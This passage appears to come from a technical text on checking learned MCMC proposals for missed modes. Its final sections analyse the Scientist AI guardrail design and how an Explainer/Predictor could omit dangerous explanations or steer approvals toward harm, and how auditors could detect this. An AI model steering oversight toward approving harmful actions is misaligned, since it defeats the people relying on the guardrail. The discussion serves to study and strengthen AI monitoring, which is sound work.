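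Flows need further checks because their density formula is correct only if T is invertible. If T sends two values of z to the same point, the formula counts only one of them. The program can map a sample of points forwards and then backwards to check that each returns to where it started. It can also compare the Jacobian determinant from the network's code with one calculated by differentiating T, which takes roughly as many extra evaluations as there are dimensions. Both tests can miss faults at points outside the sample.

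All this requires the supplier to hand over the network itself. If the supplier offers only a service that returns draws and densities, the user can only count how many proposals fall in regions whose probability under q is known. These counts reveal large discrepancies in regions that should receive many proposals, but not in a region that should receive one in a million.

The user should choose the random seed after the supplier has delivered the network, so that nobody can fit the network to a particular sequence of random numbers. The chains should start from the prior or from modes found independently of the network, since starting points drawn from the network add almost no information about what it omits. These chains may need a longer burn-in. The program should keep every draw and stop at a length fixed in advance, so that nobody can select draws or a stopping point after seeing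 the results.

None of this prevents a network from giving B a probability of 10⁻³⁰. But the computed density is still correct in that case, so the omission slows convergence without changing the limit. A defensive mixture can reduce the problem.

### Freezing the network during the recorded run

A network that keeps learning during a run can stop the chain from converging to the target. The simplest safeguard is to train the network in a pilot run, freeze it, and then start a new run whose draws are recorded. The user has to discard the pilot's draws, and the frozen network can't learn from a new mode that appears in the recorded run. If one appears, the user can retrain the network and start another recorded run, but should report both recorded runs.

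The recorded run should not start from the network's training data. Ciarella and colleagues showed why on a graph of 250 nodes, each with one of ten colours. They trained a network on 1,000 equilibrium configurations, then started chains from fresh equilibrium configurations, from the training data and from the network's own draws. The acceptance rate was vanishingly small from the fresh configurations, while from the other two it was higher at first and then fell. An overfitted network gives its training points too much density, so their weights are low and a chain leaves them easily, but equally typical points outside the training set have high weights, and a chain sticks there. With 100,000 training configurations, the acceptance rate was good from fresh starts too.

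### Comparing several networks

If several networks miss different modes, the user can average their densities and propose from the mixture. At any point, the weight under a mixture of M networks is at most M times the weight under the network that covers the point best. The mixture therefore assigns far too little density only where every network does. Hackett and colleagues note the drawback that every proposal requires computing the density under all M networks.

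We can also check one network against another without knowing Z, because their densities are already normalised. Suppose network 1 covers only A and network 2 covers both modes equally, so the ratio q₂/q₁ is ½ at every draw from network 1. The average ratio would be 1 if network 1 proposed points everywhere that network 2 does, so an average of ½ means that half of network 2's mass lies where network 1 doesn't propose.

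Separate training runs sometimes differ in this way. Ciarella and colleagues trained networks with the reverse divergence on the mean-field Ising model, whose low-temperature distribution has two mirror-image modes. For large systems, nearly every training run produced a network that covered only one mode. If each run is equally likely to keep either mode, the chance that five independent networks all keep the same mode is 1 in 16.

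Retraining with a different seed can also reveal milder faults. Hackett and colleagues trained two networks on the same target, changing only the seed. The networks had similar acceptance rates and forward divergences, but the ESS rate, estimated from target samples, was well above zero for one and close to zero for the other.

Networks trained in the same way can miss the same regions. If all five networks learn from one chain that never left A, none of them has data from B, and changing the seed does not help. They can also all miss B if they share an objective and an initial distribution from which training rarely finds it. If the shared setup makes each network miss B with probability 0.99, all five miss it about 95 per cent of the time. Comparing networks is more informative when they come from different suppliers and learn from different data with different objectives.

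### Coupled chains

*Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo methods with couplings* (Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé, 2020) runs chains in pairs. Both chains follow the same sampler, but one is a step ahead, and shared random numbers make them likely to land on the same point. From then on they move together. If X is the leading chain, Y the other, and τ the first step at which X_τ = Y_{τ−1}, the estimate of the average of f from one pair is

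f(X₀) + Σ [f(X_t) − f(Y_{t−1})], summed over t from 1 to τ − 1.

The sum corrects for the starting point. Y_{t−1} has the same distribution as X_{t−1}, so the expected value of each term is the expected change in f from one step to the next. Adding these expected changes to the expected value of f(X₀) gives the long-run average. If the meeting times are not too heavy-tailed, the estimate is unbiased even though each pair runs for a finite time.

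With an independent proposal, the program can give both chains the same proposed point and the same random number for the accept/reject step. The chains meet when both accept the point. In the two-mode example with both chains started in A, all the weights are equal until a proposal lands in B, so the chains nearly always meet on their first joint step. The pair then gives an estimate near −5, although the correct mean is 0.

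A rare event keeps the estimate unbiased. With probability 10⁻⁶, the leading chain enters B on its first step while the other is in A. The two then take 500,000 steps on average to meet, and each step adds about 10 to the sum, so such a pair returns about 5 million on average. Weighted by its probability, this adds 5 to the expected value and cancels the −5. A user who runs a thousand pairs has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing only values around −5.

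Couplings reveal B much more readily if some chains start there. When the two chains of a pair start in different modes, they also need about 500,000 steps to meet, so the user notices that they haven't met. Couplings remove the bias from burn-in, but finding a missed mode still depends on the starting points. They don't correct a false density either, since the estimate is then unbiased for the wrong distribution.

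### Learned proposals on hard targets

Whether these safeguards are worth the effort depends on how much the network speeds up sampling. Physicists have tested this speedup on *spin glasses*, grids of magnetic spins whose neighbours interact with random strengths and signs, so that no arrangement satisfies every interaction.

Ciarella and colleagues started with an easy case, a two-dimensional spin glass with 100 spins. At the lowest temperature where they measured the local sampler, that sampler took about 0.12 seconds to reach a nearly independent configuration. Network proposals took about 0.001 seconds, and the advantage grew at lower temperatures. Training took five minutes per temperature on a laptop, so the faster sampling makes up for the training time after about 2,500 independent draws.

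The hard case was the graph with ten colours, in which each node has 40 neighbours on average. The energy of a colouring is the number of edges that join two nodes of the same colour. Below a temperature of about 0.18, the time local samplers need grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Every learned sampler Ciarella and colleagues tried failed, most of them well above that temperature.

The networks failed differently depending on their training. Those trained on equilibrium samples proposed colourings with too much energy, and the acceptance rate fell exponentially as the temperature dropped. At a temperature of 0.5, the method failed even with 100,000 correct training samples. Those trained on the reverse divergence kept a good acceptance rate, but their chains stayed within the small part of the space the networks had learned. A user would notice the low acceptance rate immediately,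 but would have to check how similar the chain's configurations remain over time to notice the confinement. Larger networks did not help because they overfitted.

Ciarella and colleagues could study low temperatures, where no sampler works, because they could produce a correct draw without one. They picked a colouring first and then built a random graph around it. For this model, the result has the same statistical properties as drawing the graph first and then sampling a colouring from its equilibrium distribution. The method resembles simulation-based calibration, where the parameter value used to simulate the data is a correct posterior draw. A user whose problem allows such a construction has a reference that does not depend on the network.

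Del Bono and colleagues report success on three-dimensional spin glasses, but for a different task, finding the configuration with the lowest energy. Their *Global Annealing* starts with 131,072 configurations at a high temperature, trains a network on them, lowers the temperature, updates the configurations with network proposals and local moves, and repeats. They compared it with *simulated annealing*, which uses only local moves, and with *population annealing*, which also copies low-energy configurations and drops others as the temperature falls.

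Global Annealing needed local moves. On a hard instance with 1,000 spins, it almost always failed without them, but with 15 sweeps of local moves per network proposal it beat simulated annealing. Population annealing was faster than Global Annealing on most of 200 instances of this size, partly because it needs no training, but on some hard instances it didn't reach a 90 per cent success rate within about 550 seconds. On ten instances with 2,744 spins, Global Annealing was clearly faster. Its slowest run took less than 3,000 seconds, while the fastest for population annealing took more than 2,000.

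This is good evidence for one kind of optimisation, in a field where other researchers have contested earlier claims of superiority, but it is weaker evidence about sampling. Global Annealing found the lowest energy even though its configurations did not match the equilibrium distribution at intermediate temperatures, and Del Bono and colleagues leave open whether it samples well. They also point out that an exact network's moves would be equivalent to the swaps in parallel tempering. The method should then share parallel tempering's weakness on narrow modes, which would be missing from the first training set.

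### Passing doubtful cases to full MCMC

When a user has thousands of data sets, running every safeguard on each one takes too long. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) proposes a staged procedure that uses the network where it seems reliable and MCMC elsewhere.

1. Train an amortised network on simulated data and check it with simulation-based calibration.
2. For each real data set, compare its summary statistics with those of the simulations. If it is no further from their average than 95 per cent of the simulations are, accept the network's draws.
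3. Otherwise, calculate importance weights and smooth them. Accept the weighted draws if Pareto k is at most 0.7.
4. If k is higher, start 2,048 short chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from the network's draws, and accept the result if nested R-hat is below 1.01.

They tested this on four problems. The table gives the number of data sets accepted at each stage and the total computing time. The last column gives the estimated time to run MCMC on every data set.

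| Problem | Network alone | Weighted draws | MCMC | Not accepted | Minutes, staged | Minutes, all MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value distribution | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Regression with yes/no outcomes | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Perception in mice | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decision-making | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

Li and colleagues compared up to 100 results from each stage with reference posteriors. The draws accepted from the network alone were less accurate than the others but still good for most data sets. The models had between three and ten parameters, and they warn that training becomes harder with more than about ten.

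Each stage can miss a mode that the network omits. The first test checks only whether the data are typical and never evaluates the posterior at the network's draws, yet it accepted 90 per cent of the data sets in the decision-making problem. Pareto k does not respond to a mode that the network never proposes. The final MCMC stage starts its 16 groups of chains from the network's draws, so nested R-hat is unlikely to reveal the omission either.

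The workflow is modular, and Li and colleagues suggest that when the stakes are high, users send every data set through the weighting stage and, if needed, on to MCMC. A random audit would take less computing time. After the network has produced its output, the user picks 300 of the accepted data sets at random and runs full MCMC on them from starting points independent of the network. If the network fails on at least 1 per cent of the accepted data sets, the audit has at least a 95 per cent chance of including a failure. In the decision-making problem, 300 runs would take about four hours, compared with eleven for the whole workflow. Independent starts are also practical, because starting from the network's draws shortened the burn-in on only two of the four problems. It made little difference on a third and was slower at first on the fourth.

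### A checklist

For a single important data set, the safeguards fit together in this order.

1. Write down the quantities of interest, the number and length of the chains, α and q₀ before looking at any output.
2. Search for modes without the network, and list the symmetries of the target.
3. Train the network, freeze it and save a copy. Check that its draws match its density.
4. Run simulation-based calibration on the complete sampler, including a test quantity that distinguishes the known modes.
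5. Choose a new random seed, and start the chains from the prior and from the modes found in step 2.
6. Alternate network, local and symmetry moves. Save every proposal with its weight, and record acceptances separately for each kind of move.
7. Calculate R-hat, chain ESS, the longest rejection streaks and the largest raw weight, using every chain that was started.
8. Compare the share of draws in each mode with the results of the search, a tempering run or a second network trained on different data.
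9. If a check fails, find the cause and start a new run. Keep the failed run in the record.

### Wording the result

It is better to report which regions the chains reached and how large a region they could have missed than to report that they converged, which a user cannot know. With the defensive mixture, the user can make such a statement regardless of how well the network was trained. With α = 0.1, about 4,000 of the 40,000 proposals come from q₀, so any given region that holds at least 0.075 per cent of q₀'s probability has at least a 95 per cent chance of receiving one or more of them. For the normal q₀ with standard deviation 240, an interval near the centre holds that much if it is at least 0.45 wide.

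If the run in the example had found only A, the user could write:

We ran four chains of 10,000 steps and discarded none. They reached one mode, near −5. A tenth of the proposals came from a fixed normal distribution with standard deviation 240, so the chains would probably have proposed a point in any second mode wider than about 0.5 near the centre of that distribution. A search from 1,024 random starting points found no other mode. The estimates assume that no narrower mode exists.

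Without the broad component and the search, the user would have to drop the second and third sentences. The user could report only that the chains found one mode using proposals from a network whose coverage nobody had checked, and that the estimates describe the target within that mode.

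## The same problem in an AI predictor that averages over proposed explanations

Some researchers want to build AI systems that judge whether an action is safe by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence. If a trained network proposes the explanations, it can miss one the same way a sampler misses a mode.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called *Scientist AI*. It would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One of its main uses would be as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when harm is too likely. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. It weights each theory by its posterior probability, using a prior that halves for every extra bit needed to state the theory. If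 two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the average still reflects the danger, whereas a system that picked one theory might miss it.

No computer can sum over every possible theory. Bengio and colleagues considered MCMC but judged it too slow and inaccurate, because chains have difficulty moving between modes. They would instead use methods such as GFlowNets, which train a network to generate objects with probability proportional to an unnormalised density. If the training loss is exactly zero, the network has the correct distribution, and more computation should bring it closer to that distribution. Like the convergence theorem for MCMC, this guarantee holds in the limit.

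They acknowledge that a network trained for a finite time can miss modes. They compare the search for modes to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and say there is "never any guarantee" of finding them all. As a partial remedy, they would give the system every existing scientific theory to evaluate. This does little to help it find explanations specific to a new situation, such as a hidden fault in one software update. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025), which trains a GFlowNet to sample chains of reasoning about images, also says that efficient and diverse exploration remains a challenge.

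### How the system weights proposed explanations

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version of the design. A network called the *Predictor* estimates the probability that a statement is true. It can answer a question directly or with the help of a second learned component, the *Explainer*.

1. The Explainer samples a small set of statements that might help to explain the case, sometimes with a structure that links them.
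2. The Predictor gives each statement a probability and samples whether it is true.
3. The Predictor answers the question given these sampled truth values.
4. The system repeats this for several sets of statements and averages the answers.

Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". They describe a plain average, without importance weights or an accept/reject step to correct for how often the Explainer proposes a statement.

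In one case the average needs no correction. Suppose two explanations fit the evidence about a proposed action. Explanation A has a posterior probability of 95 per cent and implies a 0.001 probability of harm. Explanation B has 5 per cent and implies 0.8. If the Explainer proposes only the statement "A is true", a perfect Predictor still gives

P(harm) = P(A)P(harm|A) + P(not A)P(harm|not A) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 0.041.

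The same would be true for any other statement, provided the Explainer chooses it without seeing the sampled truth values. The Explainer determines how the system divides the question, and a perfect Predictor gives the same answer for every division.

A real Predictor may estimate the probability of harm poorly for the case where A is false, because nothing has led it to take B into account. If it gives 0.001 in that case too, the overall answer is 0.001. The 2025 design is more vulnerable to this problem because its world model generates whole theories, and a theory's influence depends on how often the network generates it. If the network never generates B, the answer is again 0.001.

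### One omitted explanation

A guardrail that blocks any action whose probability of harm is above 0.01 would block the action given the correct answer of 0.041, but allow it given 0.001. The 2026 guardrail instead withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least some threshold α, compared with giving no answer. If the probability of harm is 0.001 when the system gives no answer, the correct increase is about 3.75, but the computed increase is zero when B is omitted.

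An honest system can make the same mistake by chance. Suppose the Explainer does propose B, and the Predictor correctly gives it a probability of 0.05. If the system draws ten independent samples of B's truth value, there is a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, that all ten are false, and the answer is then 0.001. If B comes out true exactly once, which happens 32 per cent of the time, the answer is 0.081. It takes 59 samples to have a 95 per cent chance that B comes out true at least once.

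Once the Explainer has named B, the system could avoid this sampling error by calculating the answer with B true and with B false, then weighting the two answers by the Predictor's probabilities. This gives 0.041 every time. But k statements have 2ᵏ combinations of truth values (1,024 for ten statements), so full enumeration is practical only for small sets. It also cannot account for an explanation that the Explainer never names.

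### Separating bad luck from steering

A user who sees ten draws without B cannot tell whether the system missed B by chance or tends to avoid it, but many queries can separate these possibilities. Suppose an auditor writes 100 test cases, each with a dangerous explanation that should have a posterior probability of 5 per cent. With ten draws per case, a sampler that draws from the correct posterior misses that explanation in about 60 cases, give or take 5. If the system misses it in all 100, chance is not a plausible explanation. Even with only six cases, a correct sampler would miss all six only about 5 per cent of the time.

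The auditor has then shown that the omission is systematic, but an Explainer that never learned about explanations of this type would produce the same result. To look for steering, the auditor could add 100 cases where the 5 per cent explanation makes the action safer. If the system misses 80 of the dangerous explanations and 60 of the reassuring ones, the difference is about three standard errors, so the omissions probably favour approval.

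Even this would not establish intent, because dangerous explanations might be rarer in the training data, or people might describe them in more varied language. The auditor could check this by matching the two groups for how common and complicated the explanations are, or by retraining on data that contain more dangerous explanations. Whatever its cause, the bias matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the guardrail.

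Pooling, like simulation-based calibration, works poorly if the system omits dangerous explanations on only a few inputs. An auditor who suspects particular inputs could test those directly instead.

### Why Bengio and colleagues expect steering to be rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that steers people towards a serious harm that no single mistake could cause. To cause such a harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate risk on many related queries while keeping its answers consistent. Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it doesn't directly select for the combination of errors needed to cause the harm.

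They turn this into a bound. Group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be a limit on how much training can multiply this share within a band. At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof just adds up the bands, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small there, but finding none would not prove it.

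The paper illustrates why R might be tiny with a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm requires the guardrail to approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, which is used here only for illustration.

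Suppose one Predictor in a thousand always omits the explanation that a user is becoming dependent on the chatbot. That omission could cause errors on all 10,000 messages, so R would be at least 0.001 in some band. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where the training loss hardly changes.

A rare omission could be such an error, because averaging over all training queries makes its penalty tiny, as it does for the forward divergence. Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to safety-related queries, but this would increase the penalty only if those queries include the relevant kind of case.

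They also argue that training would discourage steering through false explanations, because the Predictor scores every statement the Explainer proposes and inconsistent probabilities are penalised. This argument is reasonable when the reasoning contains a false step, but weaker when it leaves something out. In the example, A does have a probability of 95 per cent and does imply little harm, so a reader who checks each stated step finds nothing wrong.

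### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only harm from hidden goals in the Predictor. It excludes uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, so errors from ten unlucky draws fall outside it. Bengio and colleagues also exclude finite-sample and finite-compute corrections from their accuracy claims. Other exclusions include deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, training data chosen to mislead, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The argument also depends on the assumption that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment.

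The accuracy result does address confident errors, such as an answer of 0.001 when the posterior gives 0.041. The proof shows that the share of queries on which the Predictor is far more confident than the posterior goes to zero as training continues. However, it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive, which already implies that omissions like this become rare.

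For finite computation, they recommend setting safety margins in proportion to the approximation error and giving no answer when uncertainty is large. But the error is hard to estimate. If all ten draws give 0.001, their spread is zero, which suggests that no margin is needed. The actual error is 0.04, four times the guardrail's threshold, so a margin that large would block every action.

### Checks when one system proposes and scores

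In the earlier examples, the user could calculate the unnormalised target density at any point without the network. Here the Predictor, which is also a trained network, supplies the probabilities of both the explanations and the answers. An accept/reject step that used these probabilities could correct the Explainer's proposals, but it would preserve any error in the Predictor. Several checks still work if the Predictor scores explanations correctly.

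| Check | When it reveals that B is missing |
|---|---|
| Repeat the query with new random draws | The Explainer sometimes proposes B |
| Add up the probabilities of competing explanations | The Predictor gives A its correct 95 per cent |
| Compare the direct answer with the average | The direct answer takes B into account |
| Have someone else propose explanations | They think of B, and the Predictor scores it correctly |
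| Use test cases with known answers | The cases include explanations like B |

Adding up the probabilities of the proposed explanations is the simplest of these. If the Explainer proposes only A, the total is 0.95, so 5 per cent of the posterior is unaccounted for. This resembles comparing the average importance weight with a known normalising constant, except that here the correct total is 1. The method works only if the explanations are mutually exclusive.

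A cautious guardrail could treat harm as certain in the unexplained 5 per cent. The upper bound on the probability of harm would then be 0.051, which exceeds the threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail would block the action. Even if each proposed explanation implied a harm probability of only 0.001, the explanations would have to cover at least 99.1 per cent of the posterior for the guardrail to approve an action. The rule might therefore block many safe actions, and it fails if the Predictor wrongly gives A a probability of 1.

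Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current language models, none of them trained as a Scientist AI. Each model read a short set of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate calls, it gave the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. Potash then checked how closely the direct answer matched the average over causes.

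The average gap in log-odds ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Omitting B in the example would produce a clearly noticeable gap of 3.75 if the direct answer were correct. If the direct answer also ignored B, the gap would be zero.

Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model. This is partly automatic, because two different answers cannot both be right. Where the gap exceeded 0.5, the average was closer to the truth in 64 per cent of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the direct answer had the smaller mean error for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash also supplied the list of possible causes, so the test measured how consistently the models scored explanations, not whether they would have thought of them.

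A person or a different model can fill that gap by suggesting explanations, and the user can then ask the Predictor how probable each one is and how much harm it implies. If the Predictor gives B a probability of 0.05 and a harm probability of 0.8, the error came only from the Explainer. But the Explainer also chooses which hidden statements the Predictor learns about during training, so the Predictor may score B inaccurately if the Explainer never proposed anything like it. Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the Explainer to include x among the possible explanations whenever a query involves someone's claim that x is true, but this protects B only if somebody has already suggested it.

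An auditor can use test cases with known outcomes instead of relying on the Predictor's scores. Suppose the Predictor gives a harm probability of 0.001 in each of 100 independent cases where the correct figure is 0.041. The chance that at least two cases end in harm is 92 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent if 0.001 were correct. For severe harms, the auditor would have to use simulations or past cases, and both might lack the kind of explanation that matters.

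Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between versions of the Predictor based on the errors those versions make after deployment, because this could reward versions that make the world easier to predict. Developers can choose using data fixed in advance, and they can add later outcomes to the data for a new training run. An auditor should therefore prepare the test cases before deployment.

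Outside checks are easier to add to the system around the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor's assessments with varied and partly independent controls. A useful control against omitted explanations would draw its list of possible dangers from a source other than the Explainer, and would be able to block an action even when the Predictor assigns those dangers a low probability.
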